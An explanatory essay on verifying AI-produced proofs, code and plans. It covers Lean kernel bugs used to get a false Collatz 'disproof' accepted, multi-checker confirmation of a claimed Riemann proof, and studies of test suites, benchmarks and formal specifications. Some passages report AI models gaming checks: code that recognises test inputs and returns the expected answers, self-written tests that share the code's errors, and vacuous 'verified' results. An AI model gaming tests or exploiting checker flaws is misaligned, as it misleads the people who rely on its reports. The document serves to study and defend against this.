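Until 2026 this was mostly a theoretical worry. On July 22, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that a user had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious program could exploit the bug to get any theorem accepted, but only by running in the same process as the kernel, where simpler attacks already worked. Comparator was not affected.

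Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it.

The supposed disproof relied on a bug in Lean's kernel, which de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The kernel dropped part of certain nested data types before checking it. A nonsensical term there could make the kernel accept a proof of "False", from which every other statement follows. Lean's ordinary front end catches such terms, so the proof worked only if its definitions went directly to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example and reported it on July 28, and the developers had a fix within an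 hour. According to Lean's notes (2026) for the repaired version, the bug worked even against Comparator.

As a safeguard, Lean users could run a second kernel written by someone else. But nanoda, the main alternative, also accepted the false disproof, because it had an unrelated bug and Kumar's proof happened to trigger both bugs. The version of nanoda that accepted the proof was a week old, and a newer version without the bug already existed. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had carried over that part of the design, and a common origin like this is the usual reason for correlated errors.

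Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was sceptical of second kernels. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had let through, and he compared using one to towing a spare car that breaks down at the same time as the first. Evidence in favour of second kernels arrived within days. De Moura reports that a cybersecurity AI at OpenAI had found several more mistakes in the official kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Because the search was deliberate, these findings do not contradict Paulson's observation about the past, but they do suggest that the two kernels mostly fail in different places and that the Collatz case was a rare coincidence or a very well-aimed attack.

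Lean's developers responded with more checkers, including some that come with their own proofs. By December, a public test collection contained 36 checkers, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Breitner's own checker, con-leche, is written in Lean and has a formal proof that everything it accepts holds in a model built from set theory. It therefore cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

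This still requires some trust. The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could have a bug. To reduce the compiler risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. An error would now have to get past two unrelated compilers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a single command that checks a proof with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda, lean4lean and two builds of the official kernel.

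Breitner has not yet seen an AI system exploit a kernel bug without being asked to. However, *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a public bet that within a year a flawed AI-generated proof of a significant result will pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert discussion. Either a kernel bug or a subtly wrong statement would count.

### The Riemann hypothesis

These methods had their largest test so far on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, states it as the claim that all of the function's non-trivial zeros lie on the line of complex numbers whose real part is 1/2.

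The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note but no paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge put written versions at more than 250,000 pages. A referee who read 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to finish.

Nobody had to read them to find out what the theorem was. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and in number theory had examined carefully. It is a single line of code. In words, if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the "trivial" zeros (−2, −4, −6 and so on), then the real part of s is 1/2. Mathlib writes the trivial zeros as −2(n + 1) rather than −2n because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and the list has to start at −2. The statement excludes s = 1 because mathematicians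 leave the zeta function undefined there, but Lean requires it to have a value.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his checks as he ran them. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives these times for November 20:

| Time (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|
| 16:43 | All 175,187 modules had compiled without errors |
| About 18:17 | Lean's own kernel had rechecked every module and rejected none |
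| 19:05 | nanoda accepted the full proof, after 28 minutes |
| 21:19 | con-leche accepted it, after 3 minutes, and matched the theorems to the challenge file |
| About 21:55 | lean4lean had accepted every module, five of them only with a higher limit on computing steps |

The theorems used only the three standard axioms, and the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. When Sutherland last updated this log, the official kernel and Comparator were still checking the exported proof. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one data type in the proof. A newer build of con-leche accepted the proof.

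Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and an Anthropic model had also helped to write the proof. Given that overlap, readers may not want to take the log on trust, and they don't have to, because Sutherland also published the exported proof, the challenge file and the commands. Anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can run con-leche on them in minutes.

By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four of Buzzard's questions favourably. By then Comparator had also confirmed that the proved theorem was exactly Mathlib's, and con-ron had accepted the proof. The kernels had checked an export that contained only data and that hidden code in the source files could not affect. The communities declared "full confidence" in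 the proof about a day after its release, before anyone could explain how it works. These checks do not settle whether mathematicians should be satisfied with a proof they cannot read.

### The results of August 2026

OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and computer science on August 1, with Lean proofs. The proofs had no problems that a kernel could detect. They contained no `sorry`, used only the standard axioms, and came with separate statement files and settings for Comparator. Yet four weeks later, people were still arguing over whether one of the results was right.

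In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured the files to find out why. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, so a person checking what the theorems meant had to read only about a quarter of one percent of the material. But the twelve statement files introduced 218 definitions of their own to support 38 theorem statements, and a reader of these August files had to compare each new definition with the standard notion. A reader of the Riemann statement could rely on Mathlib for the meaning of each term.

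The burden was uneven, as the statement about spherical codes (ways of spreading points over a sphere) needed 60 local definitions, while one about the existence of "non-sofic" groups needed only three. OpenAI's records listed the whole release as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had done the recorded review. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that a person may have read the statements without anyone recording it.

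They also list six ways in which a formal statement can fail to match the claim it stands for:

| Mismatch | Example from Kallel and El Louadi |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers in the wrong order | A bound in the Kepler project has a constant that may differ between packings, where one constant should serve for all |
| A substitute for the original claim | The Kepler project stated density for a finite container instead of as a limit |
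| Local definitions | The 218 definitions in the August files |
| A narrower range of cases | One August file tests a property of groups only on spaces of a limited size |
| A condition that the object meets only formally | The alleged flaw in the Connes result |
| A home-made model of computation | One August file defines its own Turing machines and its own version of NP |

Some mismatches are harmless. Under the Kepler bound, the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r. As r grows, c/r shrinks to zero whether or not c depends on the packing, so each packing still satisfies the limit that Kepler proposed. Readers can use the list to decide where to look for mismatches, but Kallel and El Louadi have not yet tested it on a large set of statements.

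### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

The argument in August was about a conjecture that Alain Connes published in 1982. A group is a set with one operation, such as the symmetries of a shape under composition. Each group has an associated object called its group von Neumann algebra, and different groups often share the same one. Connes conjectured that this never happens if a group satisfies both the infinite conjugacy class (ICC) condition and Kazhdan's property (T). OpenAI's model constructed different groups that satisfy both conditions and have the same algebra.

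A critique by J. L. Nielsen appeared within a day. In the abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) was still passing on in September, Nielsen reports tracing the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and finding two separate failures. Nielsen adds that Lean accepted formal versions of both objections and that the conjecture "remains open". According to Kallel and El Louadi, a mathematician at OpenAI then rebutted the critique, and commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. Others noticed that the text looked machine-generated and that the author's institution seemed to exist only as a website. Some onlookers asked language models which side was right.

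So Lean had accepted code from both sides. If OpenAI's code proved that certain groups satisfy the ICC condition, and the critic's code proved that the same groups do not, anyone could combine the two into a proof of a contradiction. Unless Lean was unsound, the two pieces of code had to be about different groups or use different definitions. Checking the proofs with a kernel could not establish which code matched the groups in OpenAI's paper.

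The statement file answers much of the critique, though. Kallel and El Louadi, who take no side, report that it explicitly includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way. The theorem is that groups with certain properties exist. If the definitions are right, the kernel has already confirmed that the groups in the proof have those properties, even if the accompanying paper describes them badly. A critic would therefore have to find a fault in the 223-line statement or in the kernel.

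One candidate is the definition of property (T), which covers only spaces in the same universe as the group. Lean sorts its objects into levels called universes to avoid paradoxes. For a countable group this restriction should be harmless, because any failure of property (T) shows up on a space small enough for the definition to cover.

The evidence now clearly favors OpenAI's side. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) disproves the conjecture with a different pair of groups, which Zhou found with GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou also explains why OpenAI's construction works. Both constructions let a group H act on a commutative group D and combine the two into a larger group. The algebra of the larger group depends on how H moves the points of a space derived from D, and two of these spaces can match even when the groups they came from do not.

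In OpenAI's basic pair, every element of one D returns to the identity after at most two steps, while some elements of the other D need four. No element of H except the identity ever returns. Therefore, one of the larger groups contains an element that needs exactly four steps and the other does not, so they cannot be the same group.

Zhou thanks several specialists for comments on his paper. Weisstein's entry *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, on the reference site MathWorld, now lists the conjecture as disproved by OpenAI. Zhou's counterexample does not depend on OpenAI's version, so the conjecture would remain disproved even if that version had a flaw.

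Other August results caused less trouble. Andreas Thom, whose joint work with Gábor Kun was central to the proof about non-sofic groups, found emails on August 1 asking for his opinion. Thom (2026) recounts in *On the existence of non-sofic groups* that he was explaining the ideas publicly a few days later. The theorem's statement had only three local definitions, and the proof used tools he had helped build, so it is hard to say which of these mattered more.

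### Can a machine check what a statement means?

Kallel and El Louadi trace the difficulty to the philosopher James Fetzer, who wrote about verifying computer programs in 1988. Fetzer argued that a formal proof establishes relations between formal objects. It can show that a program, as a piece of mathematics, meets a specification, but not that a physical computer will behave like the mathematics, because the computer is not a formal object and nothing in the proof refers to it.

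The same argument applies to a mathematical question that people learned from papers, lectures and conversation. Suppose somebody wants a machine to check that a formal statement S expresses an informal question Q. The machine can compare S only with another formal object, so somebody first has to write Q formally, as S′. Then they have to ask whether S′ expresses Q, which is the same problem again. Adding more formal versions only postpones it, so at some point someone has to judge, without a proof, that a formal statement means what people intended.

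Bastounis and colleagues reach a related conclusion through the theory of computation. They show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem no algorithm can solve. Their result covers all possible texts, so a program might still translate most actual theorems correctly, and the statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short and barely ambiguous.

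The Riemann case is consistent with Fetzer's argument, even though the community took only about a day to confirm that the proof established the right statement. Comparator compared two formal objects, Alpöge's theorem and Mathlib's. People had already made the informal judgement when they wrote and examined Mathlib's version. Fetzer's argument shows that somebody has to make that judgement, but it leaves open when and how often. Experts can vet a statement once, and a machine can then match any number of later proofs to it.

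Vetting the statement in advance also meant that Mathlib's contributors could not have shaped it to suit Alpöge's proof, even by accident, because they did not know what the proof would look like. In the August release, by contrast, the statements and proofs came from the same producer at the same time.

Formal checks can also make the remaining judgement easier. If a file defines its own version of a standard notion, its author can prove that the definition is equivalent to Mathlib's, and readers can then ignore it. If Mathlib has no such notion, the author can prove that the new definition gives the right results in familiar cases. Testing Karazoupis's false Goldbach statement on the number 20 is enough to reveal the error. These tests don't prove that a definition is right, but a wrong definition will go unnoticed only if it passes all of them.

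Some statements in Alpöge's release lacked this history. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, the release proves similar claims about a larger family, the Dirichlet L-functions, and Artificial Wasteland observes in *The Twenty Lines* that three of these statements were written for the release. Two of them depend on a strict inequality. With "less than or equal to" in place of "less than", they would also cover genuine zeros whose real part is 0, and would be false. A proof rules out that mistake, as it would for the misstated Fermat theorem. To rule out the opposite mistake, which would leave out zeros that mathematicians care about, someone who knows what the statements should be has to read them.

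## How can AI-written code be checked without reading all of it?

Most AI-written code comes without a proof of correctness, and most people who receive it could not write the formal specification that a proof would need. They can still learn a lot about the code without reading it, by running it on well-chosen inputs or examining it with other software. These methods differ in how many inputs they cover and how much of the intended behaviour they check.

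Suppose the payroll officer has corrected her instruction. Hours worked above 40 in a week earn one and a half times the normal rate, while paid holidays earn the normal rate and don't count towards the 40. The new program handles holidays properly but has a different bug. Once an employee passes 40 hours, it pays the higher rate for all the hours worked that week, not just the extra ones. For somebody on $20 an hour with no holidays, it gives these results:

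| Hours worked | Correct pay | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | $760 | $760 |
| 40 | $800 | $800 |
| 41 | $830 | $1,230 |
| 45 | $950 | $1,350 |

### What different checks can find

Compiling the program or running a type checker on it catches mistakes such as adding a number to text. These checks examine the code without running it, so they cover every input. But they show almost nothing about whether the pay is correct, and the buggy program passes because it multiplies numbers by numbers.

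An example test runs the program on one input and compares the result with a known answer. Tests with 38 and 40 hours pass here, and a test with 45 hours fails. A pass shows only that the program is right on that input, so it helps to test inputs on both sides of every boundary in the specification.

In property-based testing, the checker writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates thousands of random inputs to look for a violation. The checker doesn't have to work out the right pay for each input. But a sensible rule can still be too weak to catch a bug. For example, the buggy program never breaks the rule that pay must be at least the hours times the normal rate and at most one and a half times that amount. For 45 hours, it pays exactly the upper limit, which the rule allows.

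Metamorphic tests compare the outputs of two related runs, which helps when nobody knows the right output for either. Doubling the hourly rate should double the pay, and the buggy program passes that test. One more hour of work should add between $20 and $30, but going from 40 hours to 41 adds $430, which exposes the bug. Testing that eight hours of paid holiday always add $160 would have caught the earlier holiday bug too. That program paid $920 instead of $880 for 36 hours of work and eight of holiday.

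If a trusted program already does the same job, a tool can run both programs on millions of inputs and compare the answers. This suits code translations and speed improvements, where the new code should behave like the old. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 speed improvements that AI agents had written and software projects had accepted. Generated tests found that 14 of them changed the code's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention, though some of these changes may have been harmless. Eight were slower than the old code at one of three workload sizes.

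Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games can check AI-written code almost completely without reading it. They have the game's machine code but not its original source code. They, or an AI system, write source code for one function, compile it with the original compiler, and compare the result with the original machine code byte by byte. If the bytes match, the function does what the original did on every input, so nobody has to choose test inputs. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that this automatic comparison makes the work well suited to AI agents. Matching code also reproduces the original's bugs, and a match can't show whether the names and comments in the new source code make sense.

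Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and watching for crashes. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and vary it further. The only specification is that the program should not crash or corrupt its memory, so fuzzing would not detect an incorrect pay calculation. Setting up fuzzing well takes skill, but AI models can now do much of the work. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes a model that wrote test programs for a dozen entry points to zlib, a common compression library. The model also compiled the library so that hidden memory errors would become visible, and reused existing tests of awkward cases as starting inputs.

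Static analysis tools look for errors without running the code. Some can rule out a type of error, such as division by zero, for every input, though they usually raise some false alarms. Others look for suspicious patterns and miss some errors. Neither kind can find the overtime bug unless someone states the overtime rule in a form the tool can use, which is the first step in formal verification.

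### How many random tests are enough?

Suppose the payroll officer draws 300 timesheets at random from last year's records, for which she knows the right pay, and the program gets them all right. If it fails on a share p of such timesheets, the chance that it passes all 300 is (1 − p)^300, which is about 4.9% for p = 1% and lower for any larger p. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

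With n tests, the limit is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, she would need three million passing tests.

The rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate for inputs drawn the same way as the tests. If all 300 timesheets came from a month without public holidays, they would give no limit for holiday weeks. If they all came from the same ten employees, they would not be independent. The rule also doesn't apply to inputs someone chooses on purpose. An employee who discovers that a negative lunch break increases his pay may enter one every week. Even a 1% failure rate would mean about three wrong payslips each payday at a firm of 300.

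The test must also detect failures. The buggy program would pass a million random tests that only check whether pay is between 1 and 1.5 times the normal rate. The rule of three would then give a correct upper bound on how often pay falls outside that range, but the program would still calculate the wrong pay for everyone who worked overtime.

The rule also assumes that the program was finished before the tests were drawn, which is easy to violate with AI systems. Suppose an AI system writes 100 versions of the program, each of which fails on 1% of timesheets. About five of them will pass all 300 tests by luck, and whichever of those five is chosen will still fail on 1% of timesheets. The same thing can happen when an agent keeps repairing one program until the tests pass. To use the rule properly, the payroll officer has to draw new timesheets after the last repair.

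### Testing the tests

Passing tests are good evidence that code is correct only if a wrong program would have failed them. Mutation testing measures this by making wrong programs on purpose. A tool makes a small change to the code, such as replacing an overtime multiplier of 1.5 with 2, and runs the tests on the altered copy, called a mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. If no employee in the payroll tests worked more than 40 hours, this mutant passes them all, and the checker learns to add a test that includes overtime.

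Some mutants cannot fail any test. In a correct payroll program, changing the overtime condition from "more than 40 hours" to "40 hours or more" changes nobody's pay, because an employee with exactly 40 hours has no overtime hours. A good set of tests may therefore score below 100%. Code coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, takes less computation to measure but is a weaker check, since a test can run a line without checking what it did.

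Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, studied whether coverage and mutation scores predict how many real bugs AI-written tests find. They had 11 language models write about 101,000 tests for 318 pieces of Java code, each in a version with a known bug and a repaired version. Some coverage measures and the mutation score were useful for comparing models when the models were given the repaired code and had to write tests that would catch bugs introduced later. Coverage was unreliable when they were given the buggy code and had to expose its bug. Mutation testing didn't apply in that case, because it starts from tests that pass on the current code, which excludes any test that reveals the bug.

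Someone who has just received a program from an AI system does not know whether it already has a bug, so a high coverage figure in the AI's report should reassure them very little.

Tests can be evaluated on real incorrect code instead of artificial mutants. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) collects several correct and several incorrect patches (changes to existing code) for the same problem, and judges a set of tests by how well they tell the two groups apart. This comparison also detects tests so strict that they reject correct programs, which a mutation score misses.

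### When the producer writes the tests

AI coding agents often write tests along with the code and report that they all pass. If an agent misreads "hours" to include paid holidays, it will probably write a test that expects $920 for the holiday week. The program passes because the code and the test contain the same mistake.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) found that tests generated by five language models detected 14% of faults when written after the faulty code and 25% when written independently of it. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the difference. The faults came from short Python programs written by the same models. Konstantinou et al. excluded programs that failed more than half of the reference tests and, for each task, kept only the remaining faulty program whose fault was hardest to expose.

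Most of the models were small and cheap, and larger ones may do better. Still, the result supports asking for tests from the specification alone, before the code exists. Even the independent tests missed three quarters of the faults, though these faults were chosen to be hard to find. Writing the tests first also doesn't help if the model misreads the specification the same way in both the tests and the code. The payroll officer can guard against that without reading any code by working out a few answers by hand, such as the $880 that the holiday week should pay.

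Tests from the project itself are better evidence, but not by as much as one might hope. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) analysed 893 runs in which an AI agent using the model Qwen3.6-27B tried to fix a known problem and passed a test it chose to run. In about half of the runs, the agent picked the test file or module that held the hidden tests for the problem, yet 28% of those patches still failed the hidden tests.

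Models sometimes pass tests without meeting the requirement behind them, for example by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Hiding some tests from the model makes this harder, as does running the tests on a clean copy of the project, where the model cannot have altered them.

### Do patches that pass the tests solve the problem?

The largest body of evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI agent writes a patch for each problem, and the benchmark runs the tests that came with the original human fix. Those tests were meant to check that fix, so they may accept incorrect patches that are quite different from it.

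In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests with a form of mutation testing. They asked a language model for plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then generated new tests to reject them. In one problem from the web framework Django, the code had to give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password. A new test used a number, and 25 patches that had passed the original test failed the new one because they did not convert the number to text.

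The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The leading agent fell from first place to fifth, as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. Some of these rejections may be mistakes, because language models wrote the new tests and helped decide which patches were equivalent to the human fix. Yu and colleagues looked for tests that rejected correct alternatives and loosened those tests.

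Tests that are too strict are also common. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the task never mentions, so they reject correct patches. Others check too little of the requested feature and accept incomplete patches. A score on such a benchmark includes both false acceptances and false rejections, which may partly cancel out.

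METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, compared test results with human judgement in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the maintainers' tests. METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches by hand and found that the projects could not have used any of them unchanged. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one got the core function wrong. The staff estimated that fixing a patch that passed would take 26 minutes on average, for tasks that had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours.

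For a larger study, METR recruited four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They approved only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted, so METR divided models' approval rates by 68% to correct for the maintainers' inconsistency. A model with 34% of its patches approved would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores. Even with the correction, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

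The maintainers rejected some of those patches because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code, and others because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Automated tests of behaviour can't detect those last two faults, which matter to whoever has to maintain the code. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after comments. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and newer models may write tidier patches. I expect the gap to shrink, but someone would have to repeat METR's study with them to know.

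### Proving that code meets a specification

A formal proof can cover every input and all the behaviour that the specification describes. Programmers often use Dafny for this, a language with a built-in verifier. Verus does a similar job for programs in the language Rust, and Lean can prove theorems about programs as well as about mathematics. In Dafny, a specification for the payroll program could look like this:

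```
method WeeklyPay(worked: real, holiday: real, rate: real)
    returns (pay: real)
  requires worked >= 0.0 && holiday >= 0.0 && rate >= 0.0
  ensures worked <= 40.0 ==> pay == (worked + holiday) * rate
  ensures worked > 40.0 ==>
    pay == (40.0 + 1.5 * (worked - 40.0) + holiday) * rate
```

The `requires` line specifies what the program may assume about its inputs, and the `ensures` lines define what it must deliver. The arrow means "implies". The code comes after these lines, and the AI system can write it in any way. Dafny turns the specification and the code into logical conditions and passes them to an automatic solver. The author often has to add hints, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats. If Dafny accepts the program, the payroll officer has to understand only the specification. Dafny would reject a program with either of the bugs she has met so far.

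AI systems have become good at supplying the hints a verifier needs. DafnyBench tests this with 782 programs from which researchers removed the hints. Claude 3 Opus succeeded on 68% of them when the benchmark came out, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reached 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro by returning the verifier's error messages to the model and letting it try again. The same system succeeded on 56.4% of 250 competition problems that required it to write the code as well as the hints.

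Breen and colleagues then ran the verified programs for the easy and medium problems on the competition's own tests. Of 127 programs, 38 passed, 83 ran out of time and six ran out of memory. None failed by giving a wrong answer. The specifications had no speed requirement, so the models could write slow programs, and translating them from Dafny into Python slowed them down further.

A missing or weak specification is more dangerous, because readers may not notice it when a program is called "verified". Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reran another team's system with Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 simple problems, ten times each. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no `ensures` line. For those programs, Dafny had proved basic facts, such as that the program finishes, but nothing about its results. The other team's system didn't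 ask for `ensures` lines, so the fault lies in reporting the acceptance rate as if it measured correctness.

Even a program with an `ensures` line can be useless. Vempaty and colleagues describe a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only a result of at least 0. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets this specification. In their system, which always ties the proof to a separate specification, 11.5% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. The most likely cause is a wrong specification, though a faulty test could produce the same result.

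One recommendation is to test the specification itself. A tool turns the `ensures` lines into a small program that checks answers, then runs it on correct and incorrect ones. For the week with 36 hours of work and eight of holiday, the payroll specification should accept $880 and reject $920. A payroll officer who can't read Dafny could supply both numbers.

Larger projects are harder to prove. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 43 software projects to write and prove in Lean, with 90 minutes for each. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. An unproven specification may lack only a proof, or the code may violate it, and the checker can't determine which. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the count is out of date, but partial results are still hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues also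 let agents submit proofs that no program could satisfy a specification. This revealed several errors in specifications that people had already reviewed, but the method can't find specifications that are too weak.

Verified code has held up well under attempts to break it. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of zlib in Lean, with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a Claude agent ran 105 million fuzzing tests on it and found no memory errors in the verified code. The agent did find two bugs in code the proof didn't cover. One was a crash in the unverified part that reads archive files, and the other was a memory error in the software that runs all Lean programs.

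The cost of such proofs has dropped sharply. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor written in Lean for Zstandard, another compression format. The format's official description gives three sample outputs for one of its tables, enough for three tests. Language models proved general facts about every such table in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. They had to change the code to make the proof easier, and the finished decompressor was ten times slower than the standard one.

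Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, roughly 240 for each of the 6,657 lines of code in the system's core, and nobody needs to read them. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The main theorem describes what may appear on the screen. For example, if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system may print only that or one of the listed error messages.

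Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to read the theorems carefully, and they missed a problem in one that was supposed to show that files survive a power failure. The theorem assumed the computer started each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it proved nothing about recovering files. An agent had recorded the flaw in a long design document that they had not read in full, and they learned of it only when they asked an agent whether all the work was finished.

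The main theorem limits what the system may print but doesn't require any output, so a system that never prints anything would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ruled that out by starting xv6 and typing a command. The proof also depends on a mathematical model of the processor, memory and devices. To check the model, they ran short pieces of machine code on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip, and proved that the model allowed the results they observed. Their evidence that the model matches real hardware comes from these tests, which can't cover everything the hardware might do.

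## How can a plan be checked before it is carried out?

A plan is harder to try out than a program. A payroll officer can run a program on hundreds of old timesheets before relying on it, but carrying out a plan even once may spend money or delete data. The checker therefore has to work out in advance what each step would do, which requires a description of how the world responds to actions. People have written full descriptions for puzzles, warehouses and some spacecraft, but not for a typical server migration or research programme, where only partial checks are possible.

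### Plans in a fully described world

Planning researchers describe a world as a list of facts that can be true or false. A state specifies which facts are true at one moment. An action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. The usual notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language.

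Imagine a one-handed robot in a hall. A parcel and a key lie on the floor, and a locked door leads to an office. The robot's goal is to get the parcel onto the office floor.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | The hand is empty; the object is on the floor of the robot's room | The robot holds the object |
| Put down an object | The robot holds it | The object is on the floor; the hand is empty |
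| Unlock the door | The robot holds the key; the door is locked | The door is unlocked |
| Go through the door | The door is unlocked | The robot, with anything it holds, is in the other room |

An AI system proposes "pick up parcel, pick up key, unlock door, go through door, put down parcel". A reader who pictures a person with two hands might well approve this. A validator, which is a program that checks plans, starts from the initial state and applies the actions one at a time. The first action is fine, but it leaves the hand full. The second requires an empty hand, so the plan fails there. This plan passes:

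| Step | Hand | Parcel | Door | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | hall floor | locked | hall |
| 1. Pick up key | key | hall floor | locked | hall |
| 2. Unlock door | key | hall floor | unlocked | hall |
| 3. Put down key | empty | hall floor | unlocked | hall |
| 4. Pick up parcel | parcel | in hand | unlocked | hall |
| 5. Go through door | parcel | in hand | unlocked | office |
| 6. Put down parcel | empty | office floor | unlocked | office |

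The shorter plan "pick up key, unlock door, go through door" meets every precondition, but the validator rejects it because it leaves the parcel in the hall.

The standard validator is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe. They built it for a planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. When a step fails, VAL can report which condition was unmet (here, that the hand must be empty), and a human planner can use that to repair the plan. Howey and colleagues also used VAL on operations plans for the Mars lander Beagle 2, whose battery charge had to stay above a minimum while solar panels recharged it and instruments drained it. The charge could be high enough at the start and end of an activity but too low in between, so VAL had to calculate it throughout the activity.

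Checking the six-step plan means looking up nine preconditions and one goal. Finding a plan can be far harder. A world with only 50 facts has up to 2^50 states, or about 10^15. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. This holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects.

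Some valid plans are too long to check, though. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 64 discs takes at least 2^64 − 1 moves, far too many for a validator to step through. A valid plan may also be a poor one. The checking program in *LexiCon* (2025), a set of planning tasks with extra constraints, can label a plan optimal only because it is given the lowest possible cost as an input.

A validator will reject every plan for an impossible task, but the user can't tell from the rejections whether the task is impossible or the producer is bad at planning. The producer may not recognise that the task is impossible. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) included ten impossible tasks among 50, such as a delivery to a city whose only truck had been removed. The models recognised an impossible task in 8.9% of runs. They wrongly called a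 possible task impossible only once in 1,440 runs, so they almost always offered a plan, whether or not one existed. These were older models not trained specifically in reasoning, and newer ones may do better.

### Letting a model propose and a validator object

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models could neither plan reliably nor check their own plans, but were good at suggesting candidates. Their LLM-Modulo design divides the work accordingly:

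1. A language model proposes a plan.
2. Several outside checkers, called critics, each test one aspect of it, such as preconditions, timing or cost.
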